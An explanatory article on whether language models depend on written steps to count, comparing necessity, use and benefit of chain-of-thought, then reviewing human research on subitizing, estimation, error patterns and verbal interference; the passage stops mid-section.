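# Whether language models need to write out steps in order to count

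## What it means for a count to depend on written steps

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use these networks to write replies to users' questions piece by piece. Some of the simplest questions are about number, such as how many names are on a list or how many letters are in a row. Determining how many items a set or sequence contains, by any method, is called enumeration. Broadly, a language model can either give the number at once or first write something else, such as a numbered list, a running tally or a few sentences of reasoning, and then give the number.

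Models often count better when they write out steps. The conclusion that they therefore count by writing, as a child counts by saying the numbers aloud, combines several claims, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

### How a model writes

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, but it can also be a numeral or a comma. To produce the next token, the model converts each token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at each position using information from earlier positions. The model then uses the numbers at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one token according to those scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It yields one new token, which the system adds to the text before running the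 model again.

A model has the same number of layers for every question, which limits how many operations it can do in a row in a single forward pass. Theorists have used this limit to prove results about what one pass can compute. Writing out steps loosens the limit, because each token written before the answer adds another forward pass and stays in the text for later passes to read. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports evidence that written steps both add computation and serve as external memory.

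For counting, Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, spell out the loop. The model holds the count so far in its internal state, writes it down as a numeral, and reads the numeral back into a new internal state at the next step. In symbols,

h₍ₜ₋₁₎ ⇒ (o₁, …, oₖ) ⇒ hₜ

where h is the internal state and the o's are the written tokens. An older type of network, the recurrent network, passes its state straight from one item to the next and needs no such detour through text.

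Later passes don't have to use what the earlier ones wrote, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which analyses a language model as a machine with several tapes, allows for written reasoning that is wrong and for later computation that doesn't use it. The original question also stays in the input, so the model can always use it directly.

Written steps are the words, numerals or marks a model puts between the question and its final answer. When they take the form of explicit reasoning, researchers usually call them a chain of thought. A direct answer has no written steps before it. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, often hidden from the user.

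### Seven letters, three ways

In the row "a, a, a, a, a, a, a", the commas keep the seven identical letters apart when software cuts the text into tokens. Zhang, Cao and You point out that this software often merges two to four consecutive letters into one token. An unbroken "aaaaaaa" might therefore reach the model as two or three tokens, which don't show how many letters they contain.

A model asked how many letters there are can answer directly, with "7" as the next token. Any counting then happened inside the network as it processed the question.

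The model can also write a numbered list (1 a, 2 a, 3 a, and so on to 7 a) before answering. This puts at least fourteen tokens between the question and the final "7".

A model can also count by partial sums, such as counting three letters, then four more, and adding 3 + 4 to get 7. *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) analyses a method like this for counting the digits in a string. The method divides the string into pieces, has the model count each piece with no intermediate reasoning, and adds the results. Each count is shorter, but the model still has to determine that the pieces hold three and four letters. (People recognise sets that small at a glance, which psychologists call subitizing, and estimate the size of larger sets when they have no time to count.) A model that uses partial sums inside a single reply also has to divide the string itself, and in a row of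 identical letters nothing shows where the first three end.

All three routes end in the same token, so a correct "7" is not enough to tell which one the model used. A visible list is not enough either, because the model could have written it without using it to count.

### Necessity, use and benefit

"The model relies on its written steps" can mean that it answers incorrectly without them (necessity), that it computes the answer from them when they are present (use), or only that they raise its accuracy (benefit).

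A formula helps to keep these apart. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) breaks the probability of an answer into two factors. Write q for the question, s for the written steps and a for the answer. Simplified a little, the probability of reaching a by way of written steps is

P(a | q) = Σₛ P(a | s, q) × P(s | q)

that is, the probability of writing a particular set of steps, times the probability of the answer given those steps and the question, summed over all the steps the model might write. The question q appears in both factors. Use is a claim about P(a | s, q): it has to change when s changes and q stays fixed. If it does not, the steps are an ornament. Necessity and benefit leave that factor alone and compare accuracy with steps to accuracy without.

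The claim that written steps are **necessary** is false if the model reliably gives the right number without them. Testing this requires rows of different lengths, because a model that answered "7" to everything would be right on any row of seven. Some models have done this with small sets. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words and asked for the length, with no reasoning tokens allowed. The smallest Qwen3.5 model they tested, with 2 billion parameters, was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96% and the 9-billion model 100%. They infer that the count already exists inside the network when the model comes to answer.

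Identical items are a harder test, because no item differs from its neighbours. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured the counting capacity of 205 models, meaning the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627, so seven items is well within the median model's range. But one frontier model reached 89 when commas separated the letters and only 19 when section signs did. A claim that models need written steps to count therefore has to specify the model, the number of items and how the items are formatted.

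A claim that counting depends on written steps also has to name the task. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per conversational turn, and asked which of two target letters had come up more often. Direct answers were on average about as good as an uninformed guess, but the same models did much better when they reasoned first. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that two of the seven, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, scored at or near ceiling on list length. So a model can do one count without written steps but, in practice, need them for another that sounds no harder.

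**Use** is ruled out if the answer stays the same after someone alters or deletes the steps. Suppose a researcher takes the model's own list for the seven letters, changes the last numeral from 7 to 8, and lets the model finish. A model that computes its answer from the numerals should now answer 8. If it still answers 7, the answer came from somewhere else. Answers that stay the same despite such changes are common outside counting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments where researchers cut a chain of thought short or planted errors in it, and the answer often did not change. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes computation, where the model works out its answer through the steps, from rationalisation, where the model has already settled on its answer and the reasoning it then writes plays no part in producing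 it.

An answer that follows the altered numeral shows that the text influenced it, but not that the text was the only influence, a limit that *Mapping Faithful Reasoning* also notes. Attention patterns are weaker evidence. In a handful of trials that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the model attended partly to its written counts when producing the final answer, which is consistent with the idea that reasoning builds the count. They acknowledge that attention does not establish causal influence. They also could not rule out that a count had formed while the model was processing the letters, and that reasoning only improved access to it. They propose changing the written counts to see whether the answer changes, but they did not run that experiment.

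**Benefit** is the easiest claim to test and the least informative. It is false if the same model does no better with steps than without them on the same rows. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Individual models gained or lost a great deal. In older tests of GPT-4o mini by Zhang, Cao and You, whether steps helped or hurt depended on the format. Steps raised accuracy at counting the letter a from 50.7% to 96.8% with 10 to 20 letters, each in its own token, but lowered it from 6.4% to 2.0% with 30 to 40 letters run together.

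The claims come apart in most of the possible ways. Imagine five models, each given the seven letters under three conditions:

| Direct answer | Answer after its own list | Answer after the last numeral is changed to 8 | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | Always 7 | 7 | None of the three |
| Always 7 | Always 7 | 8 | Use only |
| 7 in eight tries out of ten | Always 7 | 8 | Use and benefit |
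| Never 7 | Always 7 | 8 | Necessity, use and benefit |
| Never 7 | Always 7 | 7 | Necessity and benefit, but no use of the numeral |

The model in the second row can count seven letters without writing anything, but once a list is in its context, it takes its answer from the list, even when the list is wrong. A researcher who saw only the last two columns might wrongly conclude that the model cannot count without writing.

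As in the last row, a model can depend on a list without using its final number if the list supplies something else.

### What a written step can contribute

The line "3 a" in the numbered list does at least three jobs.

A written step supplies a number word. Numerals come in a fixed order that the model has seen many times in training, so a model that has just written 6 can write 7 without any grasp of quantity. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) treats reciting the number words as a prerequisite for counting, and mapping those words to quantities as the real problem. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) examined the internal states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as it generated sequences. They found little sign of a steadily growing internal tally when they told it to count with visible markers, but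 a smooth progression when they told it to count "in your mind". They suggest that explicit counting may just continue from the last number written. Explicit counting was also more accurate, so a shallow mechanism can still work well.

Each written line also marks an item as done. Counting requires one number word per item, with none skipped or counted twice, and a child manages this by pointing. In a list of different names, writing "3 Maria" serves the same purpose, because the model can find Maria in the original list and move on to the next name. In a row of identical letters, "3 a" doesn't show which a was counted. Dai and Fan use this to explain why reasoning does so little for rows of identical items. In their account, a chain of thought carries what the model can name and find again. Three models in their study handled tasks whose running value they could write down, such as following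 a chain of pointers, at loads up to several times their counting capacities. That fits the explanation, although those tasks differ from counting in other ways as well.

Writing out steps also gives a model more computation, because each token requires another forward pass, whatever the token is. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved complex problems after writing only dots in place of reasoning. Dots contain no numerals and don't indicate which item is being counted, so any gain from them has to come from the added computation. However, in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), researchers told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each intermediate result. They took the outcome as evidence that the model depended on the text it had written, beyond any benefit from the extra computation. The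 experiments used different models and tasks, and different models may benefit from written steps in different ways.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly distinguishes the content of the written text from extra computation alone, and adds a third factor, the path of hidden states that carries intermediate results inside the network. This third factor matters for counting because a model writing a row of dots might be keeping an exact tally internally at every dot, and a reader couldn't tell from the dots.

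Partial sums combine these contributions in different proportions. Writing "3 + 4" gives the model two numerals and only a few extra passes, and it marks off groups of letters rather than single letters. If a model succeeded with partial sums but failed with a row of dots of the same length, the numerals would probably explain the difference.

*Understanding LLM Failures* proposes comparisons that would settle much of this for a single question. The researcher collects a direct answer, an answer after the model's own steps, one after correct steps the researcher inserted, one after steps with a minimal error, and one after irrelevant text of the same length. For the seven letters, a gain from irrelevant text over the direct answer would suggest that extra computation helps. A further gain from the correct list would suggest that its content helps too. If the list with a minimal error runs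 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, it still has seven lines, so a model that answers 8 has followed the numeral, while a model that answers 7 may have used the number of lines or gone back to the letters.

### Silent speech and hidden text

A similar question arises about people. Adults often count by saying the number words silently, and psychologists have long wondered whether the count depends on those words or whether they merely accompany it. They mainly test this with verbal interference, which occupies a person's speech with something else during the count. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical study, likens a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

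Hou and colleagues tried to adapt the method used with people. In one condition, they told the models not to count or write any marks that might help them keep track, and they compared this to articulatory suppression, a form of verbal interference. The comparison is loose, because having to keep repeating a word stops a person from using speech to count, whereas the instruction only asks the model not to count.

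A request to answer directly may also fail to stop a model from counting in its hidden reasoning. In reasoning mode, a model may generate hundreds of tokens the user never sees, possibly including a complete numbered list, before it replies with a bare "7". In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) set out to measure how much reasoning a model can do between one token and the next. They excluded reasoning models from their benchmark, partly because the thinking steps of some could not be inspected, and capped every reply at ten tokens. Dai and Fan included reasoning models, but compared results with reasoning on and off only for the pairs in which they could verify that switching it off had worked.

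## How people's errors distinguish small sets, estimates and counts

Wrong answers reveal more than correct ones about how a person or a language model arrived at a number. People who glance at sixteen dots and guess make different errors from people who count them too fast, and psychologists use these errors to infer which method someone used.

Subitizing works almost without error, but only for up to three or four items. For larger sets, people can estimate the number or count verbally by pairing each item with the next word in the count list, which is slower but can be exact. Verbal counting uses number words to work out the quantity, whereas subitizing and estimation need them only to report the result.

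### Fast up to four, slow beyond

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons threw handfuls of beans across a table and judged at once how many had landed in a small tray. He was always right with up to four beans, made a few errors with five, and was often wrong with six to sixteen. In 1949 Kaufman, Lord and Reese named the accurate part of this ability "subitizing", from the Latin *subitus*, meaning sudden. They were studying what they called the direct reporting of number, in which a person gives a numeral for a group seen too briefly to count.

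When people can look for as long as they like, each extra item adds more to their response time in larger sets than in small ones. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, report that each extra item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds in sets of fewer than four, and 250 to 350 milliseconds in sets of more than four. At those rates, going from one item to three adds at most 0.2 seconds, while going from four to seven adds about 0.75 to 1 second.

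When a display lasts only about a fifth of a second, response times stop rising at around eight items. Mandler and Shebo (1982) attributed this to a switch to estimation. They proposed that people recognise one to three items by their shape (a point, a line, usually a triangle), count four to six or seven in their heads, and estimate larger sets. In Trick and Pylyshyn's figures, however, a third item adds 40 milliseconds or more, whereas recognition by shape alone should add no time. Trick and Pylyshyn suggest that vision can pick out a few objects in parallel, as if it had three or four markers to attach to them. When there are more objects than markers, attention has to move from one object to the next, so response times rise more steeply.

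Psychologists can tell from response times whether someone saw the number of items at a glance or counted them. Response times are less useful when people have to answer in a hurry, because a fast count and an estimate can take equally long. In that case, psychologists look at how errors grow with the size of the set.

### Three ways for errors to grow

Suppose a person judges sets of the same size n many times. The standard deviation (SD) of the answers measures how widely they scatter, and the coefficient of variation (COV) is the SD divided by the mean answer. An SD of 2 gives a COV of 0.2 when the answers average 10 but only 0.02 when they average 100.

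In estimation, the scatter grows in proportion to the quantity:

SD = w × n, so COV = wn / n = w

where w is a constant for each person. With w = 0.2, answers to a set of 4 have an SD of 0.8 and answers to a set of 16 have an SD of 3.2. The COV is 0.2 for both. This is a form of Weber's law, by which the ratio between two quantities, and not the difference, decides how easily people can tell them apart.

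Error would grow more slowly than n if each item added its own small, independent error, because some of the errors would cancel. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues, in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, instead use a model in which each item adds a fixed amount to a running total, like a cup of water poured into a tank. The noise enters when the person reads the total from memory, and it is proportional to the total. A reading that is 10% too high is off by 0.4 for a set of 4 and by 1.6 for a set of 16.

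Verbal counting does go wrong one item at a time. Let p be the chance of a slip at each item, and let half the slips skip the item and half count it twice. Each item then adds an error of −1, 0 or +1, with a variance (the square of the SD) of p. If the slips are independent, the variances add up to np, so

SD = √(np), and COV = √(np) / n = √(p/n)

With p = 0.04, the SD is 0.4 for a set of 4 and 0.8 for a set of 16, so the COV falls from 0.10 to 0.05. (For a p this small, the result would be almost the same if people only skipped items and never counted them twice.) Cordes and colleagues point out that if slips were the only source of error, people should find it easier to tell 30 from 20 than 3 from 2, contrary to what Weber's law implies for quantities in the same ratio.

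The formula depends on slips being small and independent. Someone who loses track of the tens and says "sixteen" for 26 is off by ten, and a few errors like that could hide the fall.

People can also start with one method and finish with another. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, found a COV that rose with the size of the set in some tasks where people had to match a quantity and could choose how. They suggest that people used an exact method, such as counting, until they noticed it had failed, and then estimated. Let a be the chance of failure at each item. The exact method survives all n items with probability (1 − a)ⁿ and then produces no error. Otherwise the person estimates, with an SD of wn. Averaging the variance over the two outcomes gives

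variance = (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) × (wn)², so COV = w × √(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

With w = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the exact method succeeds about 66% of the time for a set of 4 and about 19% for a set of 16. The COV rises from 0.12 to 0.18 between these sizes and approaches 0.2, the value for pure estimation, as sets get larger.

In this model, a must be the chance of failure on each item, although Frank and colleagues call it "the probability of success" in their appendix. They use (1 − a)ⁿ as the chance that the exact method works, but if a were the chance of success, that would be the chance of failing at every item. They also write that the model turns into pure estimation as a approaches 1, which is true only if a is the chance of failure.

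The worked examples compare as follows:

| Method | COV formula | Set of 4: SD and COV | Set of 16: SD and COV | As sets grow, COV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation (w = 0.2) | w | 0.8 and 0.20 | 3.2 and 0.20 | stays flat |
| Counting with slips (p = 0.04) | √(p/n) | 0.4 and 0.10 | 0.8 and 0.05 | falls |
| Counting until it fails, then estimation (a = 0.1, w = 0.2) | w√(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) | 0.47 and 0.12 | 2.9 and 0.18 | rises towards w |

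The SD rises with set size in every row, so finding that people make bigger errors on bigger sets is not enough to show which method they used. Accuracy alone isn't enough either, because the share of exactly correct answers also falls in all three.

The bottom two rows differ in whether people notice their mistakes. Someone who miscounts by one without noticing is still close to the right answer, but someone who realises that the count has gone wrong and guesses may end up much further away. Frank and colleagues suggest that people may keep counting even when it is going badly if an experimenter has told them to count, which would explain why a rising COV did not appear in earlier experiments. If a person makes no errors, the COV is zero at every size and shows no trend.

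People's estimates also depart from the simple formula. In three experiments with 113 people in total, *The Second Number-Estimation Elbow* (2019) found that average estimates rose in proportion to the true number up to about 20 dots. Above 20, they grew roughly as the true number raised to the power 0.7, so doubling the dots raised the average estimate by only about 60%. The COV partly allows for this because it divides by the mean answer rather than the true quantity, but a constant COV doesn't mean that the estimates are right on average.

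### Pressing a key with and without number words

To test the prediction for estimation, experimenters need people to work with numbers above four without counting. Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999), in *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, adapted a task from research on animals. They showed adults an odd numeral from 7 to 25 and asked them to press a key that many times, too fast to count, stopping when they felt they had reached the number. In another task, the adults estimated how many flashes they had seen in a rapid, irregular sequence. In both tasks, the average answer and the scatter grew in proportion to the target, so the COV stayed constant.

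People might have managed this by timing themselves, pressing for about as long as fifteen presses should take. Whalen and colleagues therefore asked them to reproduce time intervals, and their COVs were much higher than for key presses. Their estimates of how long a given number of presses took were also far off. So they kept track of number better than they kept track of time.

The participants might also have been counting silently. Whalen and colleagues argued against this partly from the intervals between presses, but Cordes and colleagues considered that evidence indirect. In 2001 they ran a similar task in which eight adults said "the" aloud with every press, at more than five presses a second. Six of them also did the task while counting their presses aloud, once with full number words and once starting again from "one" after each "ten". The targets ranged from 2 to 32, though not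 everyone saw all of them, and each person made 20 attempts at each target they saw.

Cordes and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of the COV against the logarithm of the target. A flat COV gives a line with a slope of 0. Slips in counting give a slope of −0.5, because

log COV = log √(p/n) = ½ log p − ½ log n

The average slope was −0.06 when people said "the", −0.51 when they counted with full number words and −0.69 when they counted in tens. The first slope is close to the prediction for estimation, and the other two are close to the prediction for slips. The same people pressed the same key in all three conditions, so differences between individuals or in the pressing are unlikely to explain the contrast.

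These samples are small, however. The full-word slope comes from five people, because one could not keep words and presses together, and its difference from zero fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The slope for counting in tens, from six people, differed significantly from zero. The slope for "the" differed significantly from −0.5 but not from zero, which fits estimation, although three of the eight people had individual slopes that differed from zero.

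The timing of the presses gives some evidence about whether people counted silently. When people counted aloud in full words, they slowed down at each new ten, since "twenty-seven" takes longer to say than "seven". When they said "the" instead, the gap between the fourth and fifth presses was the same as between the sixteenth and seventeenth. This is evidence against silent counting in full number words, but not against silent counting in tens, because people who counted aloud in tens also kept a steady pace. To rule that out, Cordes and colleagues rely on the spoken "the" and the shape of the errors.

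Saying "the" is also a second task, so a flat COV might come from the extra burden rather than from losing the ability to count verbally. The extra burden is a less likely explanation because Whalen and colleagues had already found a flat COV when people only pressed a key quickly, with no second task.

### Is subitizing just very good estimation?

If error is proportional to quantity, it is small for small sets. Some psychologists have therefore proposed that subitizing is estimation applied to small sets, where the error is usually less than half an item and disappears when the person rounds to a whole number.

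The simplest form of this idea is hard to believe. Suppose a person with w = 0.2 rounds each estimate to the nearest whole number, and the errors follow a bell curve. This person would be right about 99% of the time with one item, 79% with two and only 47% with four. To be right 95% of the time with four, the person would need a w of about 0.06, which is far more precise than people usually are with large sets.

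In *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (2008), Revkin, Piazza and colleagues tested the proposal directly. They asked 18 adults to name the number of dots in sets of 1 to 8 and, in separate blocks, in sets of 10 to 80 in steps of ten. The ratio of 1 to 2 is the same as the ratio of 10 to 20, so if only ratios matter, naming 10, 20, 30 and 40 should be as easy as naming 1, 2, 3 and 4. A patterned mask replaced the dots after a brief look, and people had one second to answer, which left little time to count. Because naming tens of dots is unfamiliar, Revkin and colleagues also gave people examples, feedback and a lot of practice.

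People made errors on 21% of trials in the small range (one to eight dots) and on 51% in the large range. They made almost no errors with one to four dots, so they must have been wrong on about 40% of trials with five to eight. In the large range, errors were already frequent at 20 and 30 dots. The average coefficient of variation was 0.05 in the small range and 0.23 in the large range, and within the small range it jumped between four and five dots.

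Revkin and colleagues also measured how well each person could tell which of two large sets had more dots. People who did this well gave less variable answers for 20 to 70 dots and for 5 to 7, but not for 2 to 4. If subitizing were the same skill as estimation, better estimators should have had an advantage on 2 to 4 dots too, but people made so few errors on these sets that an advantage would have been hard to detect.

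Research on infants and children also suggests that people process small sets differently from large ones. Revkin and colleagues describe experiments in which infants could compare sets of up to about three items but failed when one set was larger, even at a ratio they could manage when both sets were large. Le Corre and Carey, in *One, two, three, four, nothing more*, found that the scatter in children's answers for one to four items did not grow in proportion to the number, whereas in estimation it does.

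In the key-press data, by contrast, Cordes and colleagues found no break between targets of 2 to 5 and larger ones when people said "the". The COV was the same for both, and they concluded that adults represent small and large numbers in the same way. But their participants pressed a key repeatedly, while Revkin's saw all the dots at once. Cordes and colleagues allow that results for small sets might differ when people see all the items together. If subitizing is a way of picking out objects in view, there is no reason to expect it in a series of key presses.

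Experiments on attention have not settled whether people use one mechanism or two for small and larger sets. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects*, gave people a second task that demanded varying amounts of attention. As the load increased, accuracy fell severely on small sets and also suffered on larger ones, which they took as support for a single mechanism. The result counts against the idea that subitizing happens before attention is involved, but it is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, since two mechanisms could both need attention. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, found that adding a second group of items in another colour badly impaired subitizing but did not have this effect on estimates of moderate numbers.

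A single system could still produce a sharp break if it could use only a limited amount of information. Small numbers come up far more often than large ones. If the frequency P(n) of needing to judge a quantity n falls as 1/n², people need to judge seven things only 1/49 as often as one. Singling out a rare value takes more information than singling out a common one, so a system with a fixed limit on information can represent small numbers exactly but has to approximate the rest. If the system keeps its average squared error as low as the limit allows, the SD for larger numbers is proportional to 1/√P(n), and therefore to n, which matches the pattern of errors in estimation. A limit of about four bits puts the break at around four items.

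This version is compatible with Revkin's experiment, which showed that proportional error can't explain subitizing by itself. It also correctly predicts that the break will move when people get less information. When dots appear for only 40 milliseconds, people make errors even on small sets, and these errors disappear when people can look for longer. But a separate system for small sets might also need more than 40 milliseconds to work, so this evidence doesn't rule out the two-system view.

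On either view, people can tell how many items are in a set of up to about four without counting verbally. Studies that test whether counting needs words by making speech unavailable therefore have to use larger sets.

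## Experiments that keep people's speech busy while they count

The pattern of someone's errors can show that they counted, but not that they needed words to do it. To test whether words are needed, psychologists keep people's speech busy with another task, a method called verbal interference, and measure how much worse they count or match a quantity.

Experimenters keep people's speech busy in several ways. In articulatory suppression, people repeat a word or syllable such as "the" or "la" throughout the main task. In shadowing, they repeat recorded speech aloud as they hear it. Some experimenters instead give people a string of letters to remember, which people tend to rehearse silently.

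The usual explanation for why this works comes from a model of working memory, the system that holds information in mind for a few seconds. In this model, a "phonological loop" keeps words available by silently repeating them. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, give the example of remembering a security code from a text message long enough to complete a payment. Someone counting silently would use the same loop to hold "seven" until the next item arrives, but saying "the, the, the" at the same time keeps the loop busy.

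### Why a drop in accuracy isn't enough

Almost any second task makes the first one harder, so the loss of accuracy has two parts:

loss with a verbal task = cost of any second task that hard + cost of losing speech

An equally hard task without words should reduce accuracy only because people are doing two things at once. Subtracting that loss from the loss under the verbal task leaves the part caused by losing speech. Accuracy with no second task cancels out, so researchers can compare the two conditions directly. But if the verbal task is harder, the difference also includes some of that extra difficulty. De Livio and colleagues therefore think that comparing speech suppression with no second task is usually not enough.

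In 1987, Logie and Baddeley compared how different tasks interfere with counting. According to Frank and colleagues, people who rapidly repeated "the" made counting errors, while people who tapped a finger or listened to speech made far fewer. Logie and Baddeley concluded that counting relies heavily on the phonological loop.

Tapping one finger is easy, though, and may not have been a fair match for rapid speech. In 2005 Lana Trick varied the difficulty of both tasks. People repeated one letter or alternated between two, and tapped one finger or alternated between two. The alternating versions of both tasks substantially disrupted enumeration. A demanding task can therefore interfere with counting even if it involves no words, and some of the interference Logie and Baddeley found may have had little to do with speech.

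*Patterns of selective interference for a visual and manual task*, a conference summary by Trick (2003), describes an earlier experiment by Trick in which people counted dots while listening to a metronome, saying a nonsense syllable to its beat or tapping a key to its beat. Tapping interfered most with sets of one to four, and saying the syllable interfered most with sets of five or more. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain this result, because the harder task should have interfered more in both ranges. The result fits the view that people subitize small sets without words and use words to count larger ones.

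As Frank and colleagues point out, neither Logie and Baddeley nor Trick (2005) reported how much people's answers varied. We therefore can't tell from their results whether people miscounted or gave up counting and estimated. Cordes and colleagues did measure this variation, but their participants had to turn a written numeral into key presses, so the task involved number symbols. Frank and colleagues wanted a task with no number words or numerals.

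### People without words for exact numbers

A suitable task came from an earlier dispute about the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Amazon. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that their language had only three number words, roughly "one", "two" and "many", and that they could not put out the same number of objects as in another set, even by pairing the objects off. He concluded that without words for numbers they had no concept of exact quantity.

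Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson challenged this in 2008. They found that Pirahã has no words for exact quantities, and that the supposed words for "one" and "two" are relative terms. The Pirahã they tested could match even large sets when they could pair the objects one to one, but made systematic errors when they had to remember how many there had been. This suggests that people can understand that two sets match exactly without number words, but have trouble remembering an exact number without them.

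Research in Australia seemed to contradict even this weaker claim. Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues (2008) tested children aged four to seven who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa. Warlpiri marks singular, dual and plural in its grammar, and Anindilyakwa has a base-five number system that its speakers rarely use. The children did about as well as English-speaking city children at remembering numbers, adding, and matching quantities across the senses. Butterworth and Reeve suggested that children could keep track of quantities by grouping objects in space instead of using words.

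Frank and colleagues reply that the English-speaking children were not using exact numbers either. They got fewer than half of problems like 3 + 1 right, and only about 20% of problems like 5 + 3. In two of the three tasks, their errors looked like estimation errors. If neither group counted, we can't learn much from their similar scores about what counting requires. This objection weakens the Australian evidence, but it doesn't show that the children needed words.

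If exact number doesn't depend on words, English-speaking adults who can count should still match quantities exactly while a task keeps their speech busy. If it does, they should fall back on estimation, and their coefficient of variation (COV) should stay constant as the quantities grow.

### Spools of thread in a cup

In their first experiment, Frank and colleagues tested 35 adults aged 18 to 50 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the surrounding community. Participants repeated radio news aloud as they heard it over headphones, while an experimenter put down spools of thread one at a time. They then had to put out the same number of uninflated balloons while still repeating the news. The 2008 study had used the same objects and the same five tasks with the Pirahã.

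In the one-to-one task, the spools stood in an evenly spaced row, and participants could lay a balloon opposite each one. In the uneven task, gaps broke the row into groups of one to four. In the orthogonal task, the row ran away from the participant, so the balloons no longer lined up with it. In the hidden task, the experimenter hid the row behind a folder before the participant responded. In the "nuts-in-a-can" task, the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into an opaque cup, so participants never saw the whole set. Each person did every task once with each quantity from 4 to 12 and received no feedback.

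| Task | English speakers, shadowing | Pirahã |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 91% correct, COV rises | 96% correct, COV flat |
| Uneven | 97% correct, no clear trend | 89% correct, COV rises |
| Orthogonal | 86% correct, COV rises | 39% correct, COV flat |
| Hidden | 84% correct, COV rises | 43% correct, COV flat |
| Nuts-in-a-can | 54% correct, COV flat | 32% correct, COV flat |

Both groups did well when they could pair the objects, and both did worst with the cup. They differed most on the orthogonal and hidden tasks, where the English speakers' rising COV suggests a mixture of exact methods and estimation. Some English speakers described doing something like this, by splitting the hidden row into small groups in their heads, pairing spools with balloons by eye, or occasionally trying to count despite the news.

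Frank and colleagues consider the cup task the best test because it prevents these visual strategies. They conclude from the flat COV that both groups relied only on estimation in that task.

The English speakers may not have relied "exclusively" on estimation. Their average COV with the cup was 0.14. If errors follow a bell curve, someone who always estimates with that COV and rounds to the nearest whole number would be exactly right on only about 38% of trials with 4 to 12 objects. The English speakers were right on 54%. For the Pirahã, whose average COV was 0.21, the same calculation gives about 26%, against an actual 32%. People differ in how precisely they estimate, which could explain part of the gap, but some English speakers may have kept an exact count on some trials. The flat COV doesn't rule this out, because the group's COV would also be flat if a few people counted successfully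 at every size and the rest estimated.

The Pirahã result is uncertain for a different reason. Their COV with the cup rose by 0.009 per extra object, the same rate as the English speakers' COV in the hidden task. Frank and colleagues counted the English speakers' result as a rise, but the Pirahã data were much noisier, so the same slope was not statistically significant.

The experiment also had no condition without shadowing. In pilot tests, adults who could count made almost no errors when nothing else occupied them, so Frank and colleagues considered a control group unnecessary. The pilot results make it reasonable to attribute the errors with the cup to the shadowing, but they don't show that shadowing caused errors because it was verbal. Repeating a news broadcast takes a lot of attention, and an equally demanding task without words might have had the same effect.

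### Losing count on the way in

Participants could have lost the number while the spools went into the cup or while they were putting out the balloons. To test each stage separately, Frank and colleagues gave the cup task to 15 more people under three conditions. People were right 66% of the time when they shadowed only while the spools went in, 87% when they shadowed only while putting out balloons, and 53% when they shadowed throughout. The last figure is close to the 57% expected if the two stages failed independently (0.66 × 0.87 ≈ 0.57).

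Keeping people's speech busy therefore hurt their performance mostly while they were taking in the quantity. Frank and colleagues explain that someone who has counted nine spools can remember "nine" and check the balloons against it, whereas someone who couldn't count the spools has only an estimate.

But the two stages also differed in what people could see. Each spool disappeared into the cup, while the balloons stayed in a row on the table. A person who knew the target was nine could have made three groups of three, or looked over the row again after losing count. Shadowing might have interfered more in the second stage if each balloon had disappeared too.

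This experiment also shows that a flat COV is weak evidence by itself that people didn't count. People who shadowed only in the second stage were free to count the spools, and they were usually right. By the reasoning of Cordes and colleagues, this group's COV should have fallen as the sets got larger, but it showed no significant trend. Frank and colleagues attributed this to estimation during the second stage.

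Their way of measuring the COV offers another explanation. Each person gave only one answer per quantity, so there was no scatter to measure. Frank and colleagues instead took the distance between the answer and the true number and divided it by the true number. Suppose a person who is counting has a small chance p of a slip at each item. The chance of one slip in n items is then about np, and a slip puts the answer off by one. On average, the measure comes to about

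(np × 1) / n = p

which doesn't depend on n. The true COV would fall as √(p/n). When slips are rare, then, a person can count and still produce a flat line on this measure.

### Remembering letters or remembering squares

To test whether speech specifically mattered, Frank and colleagues needed a nonverbal task that was as hard as the verbal one. Shadowing has no good nonverbal equivalent. Clapping along to a rhythm involves far less information than repeating a news broadcast, and pilot tests showed that people with musical training found rhythms much easier than other people did. Earlier researchers had matched tasks by their average difficulty across a group, but one task could still be much harder than the other for a particular person.

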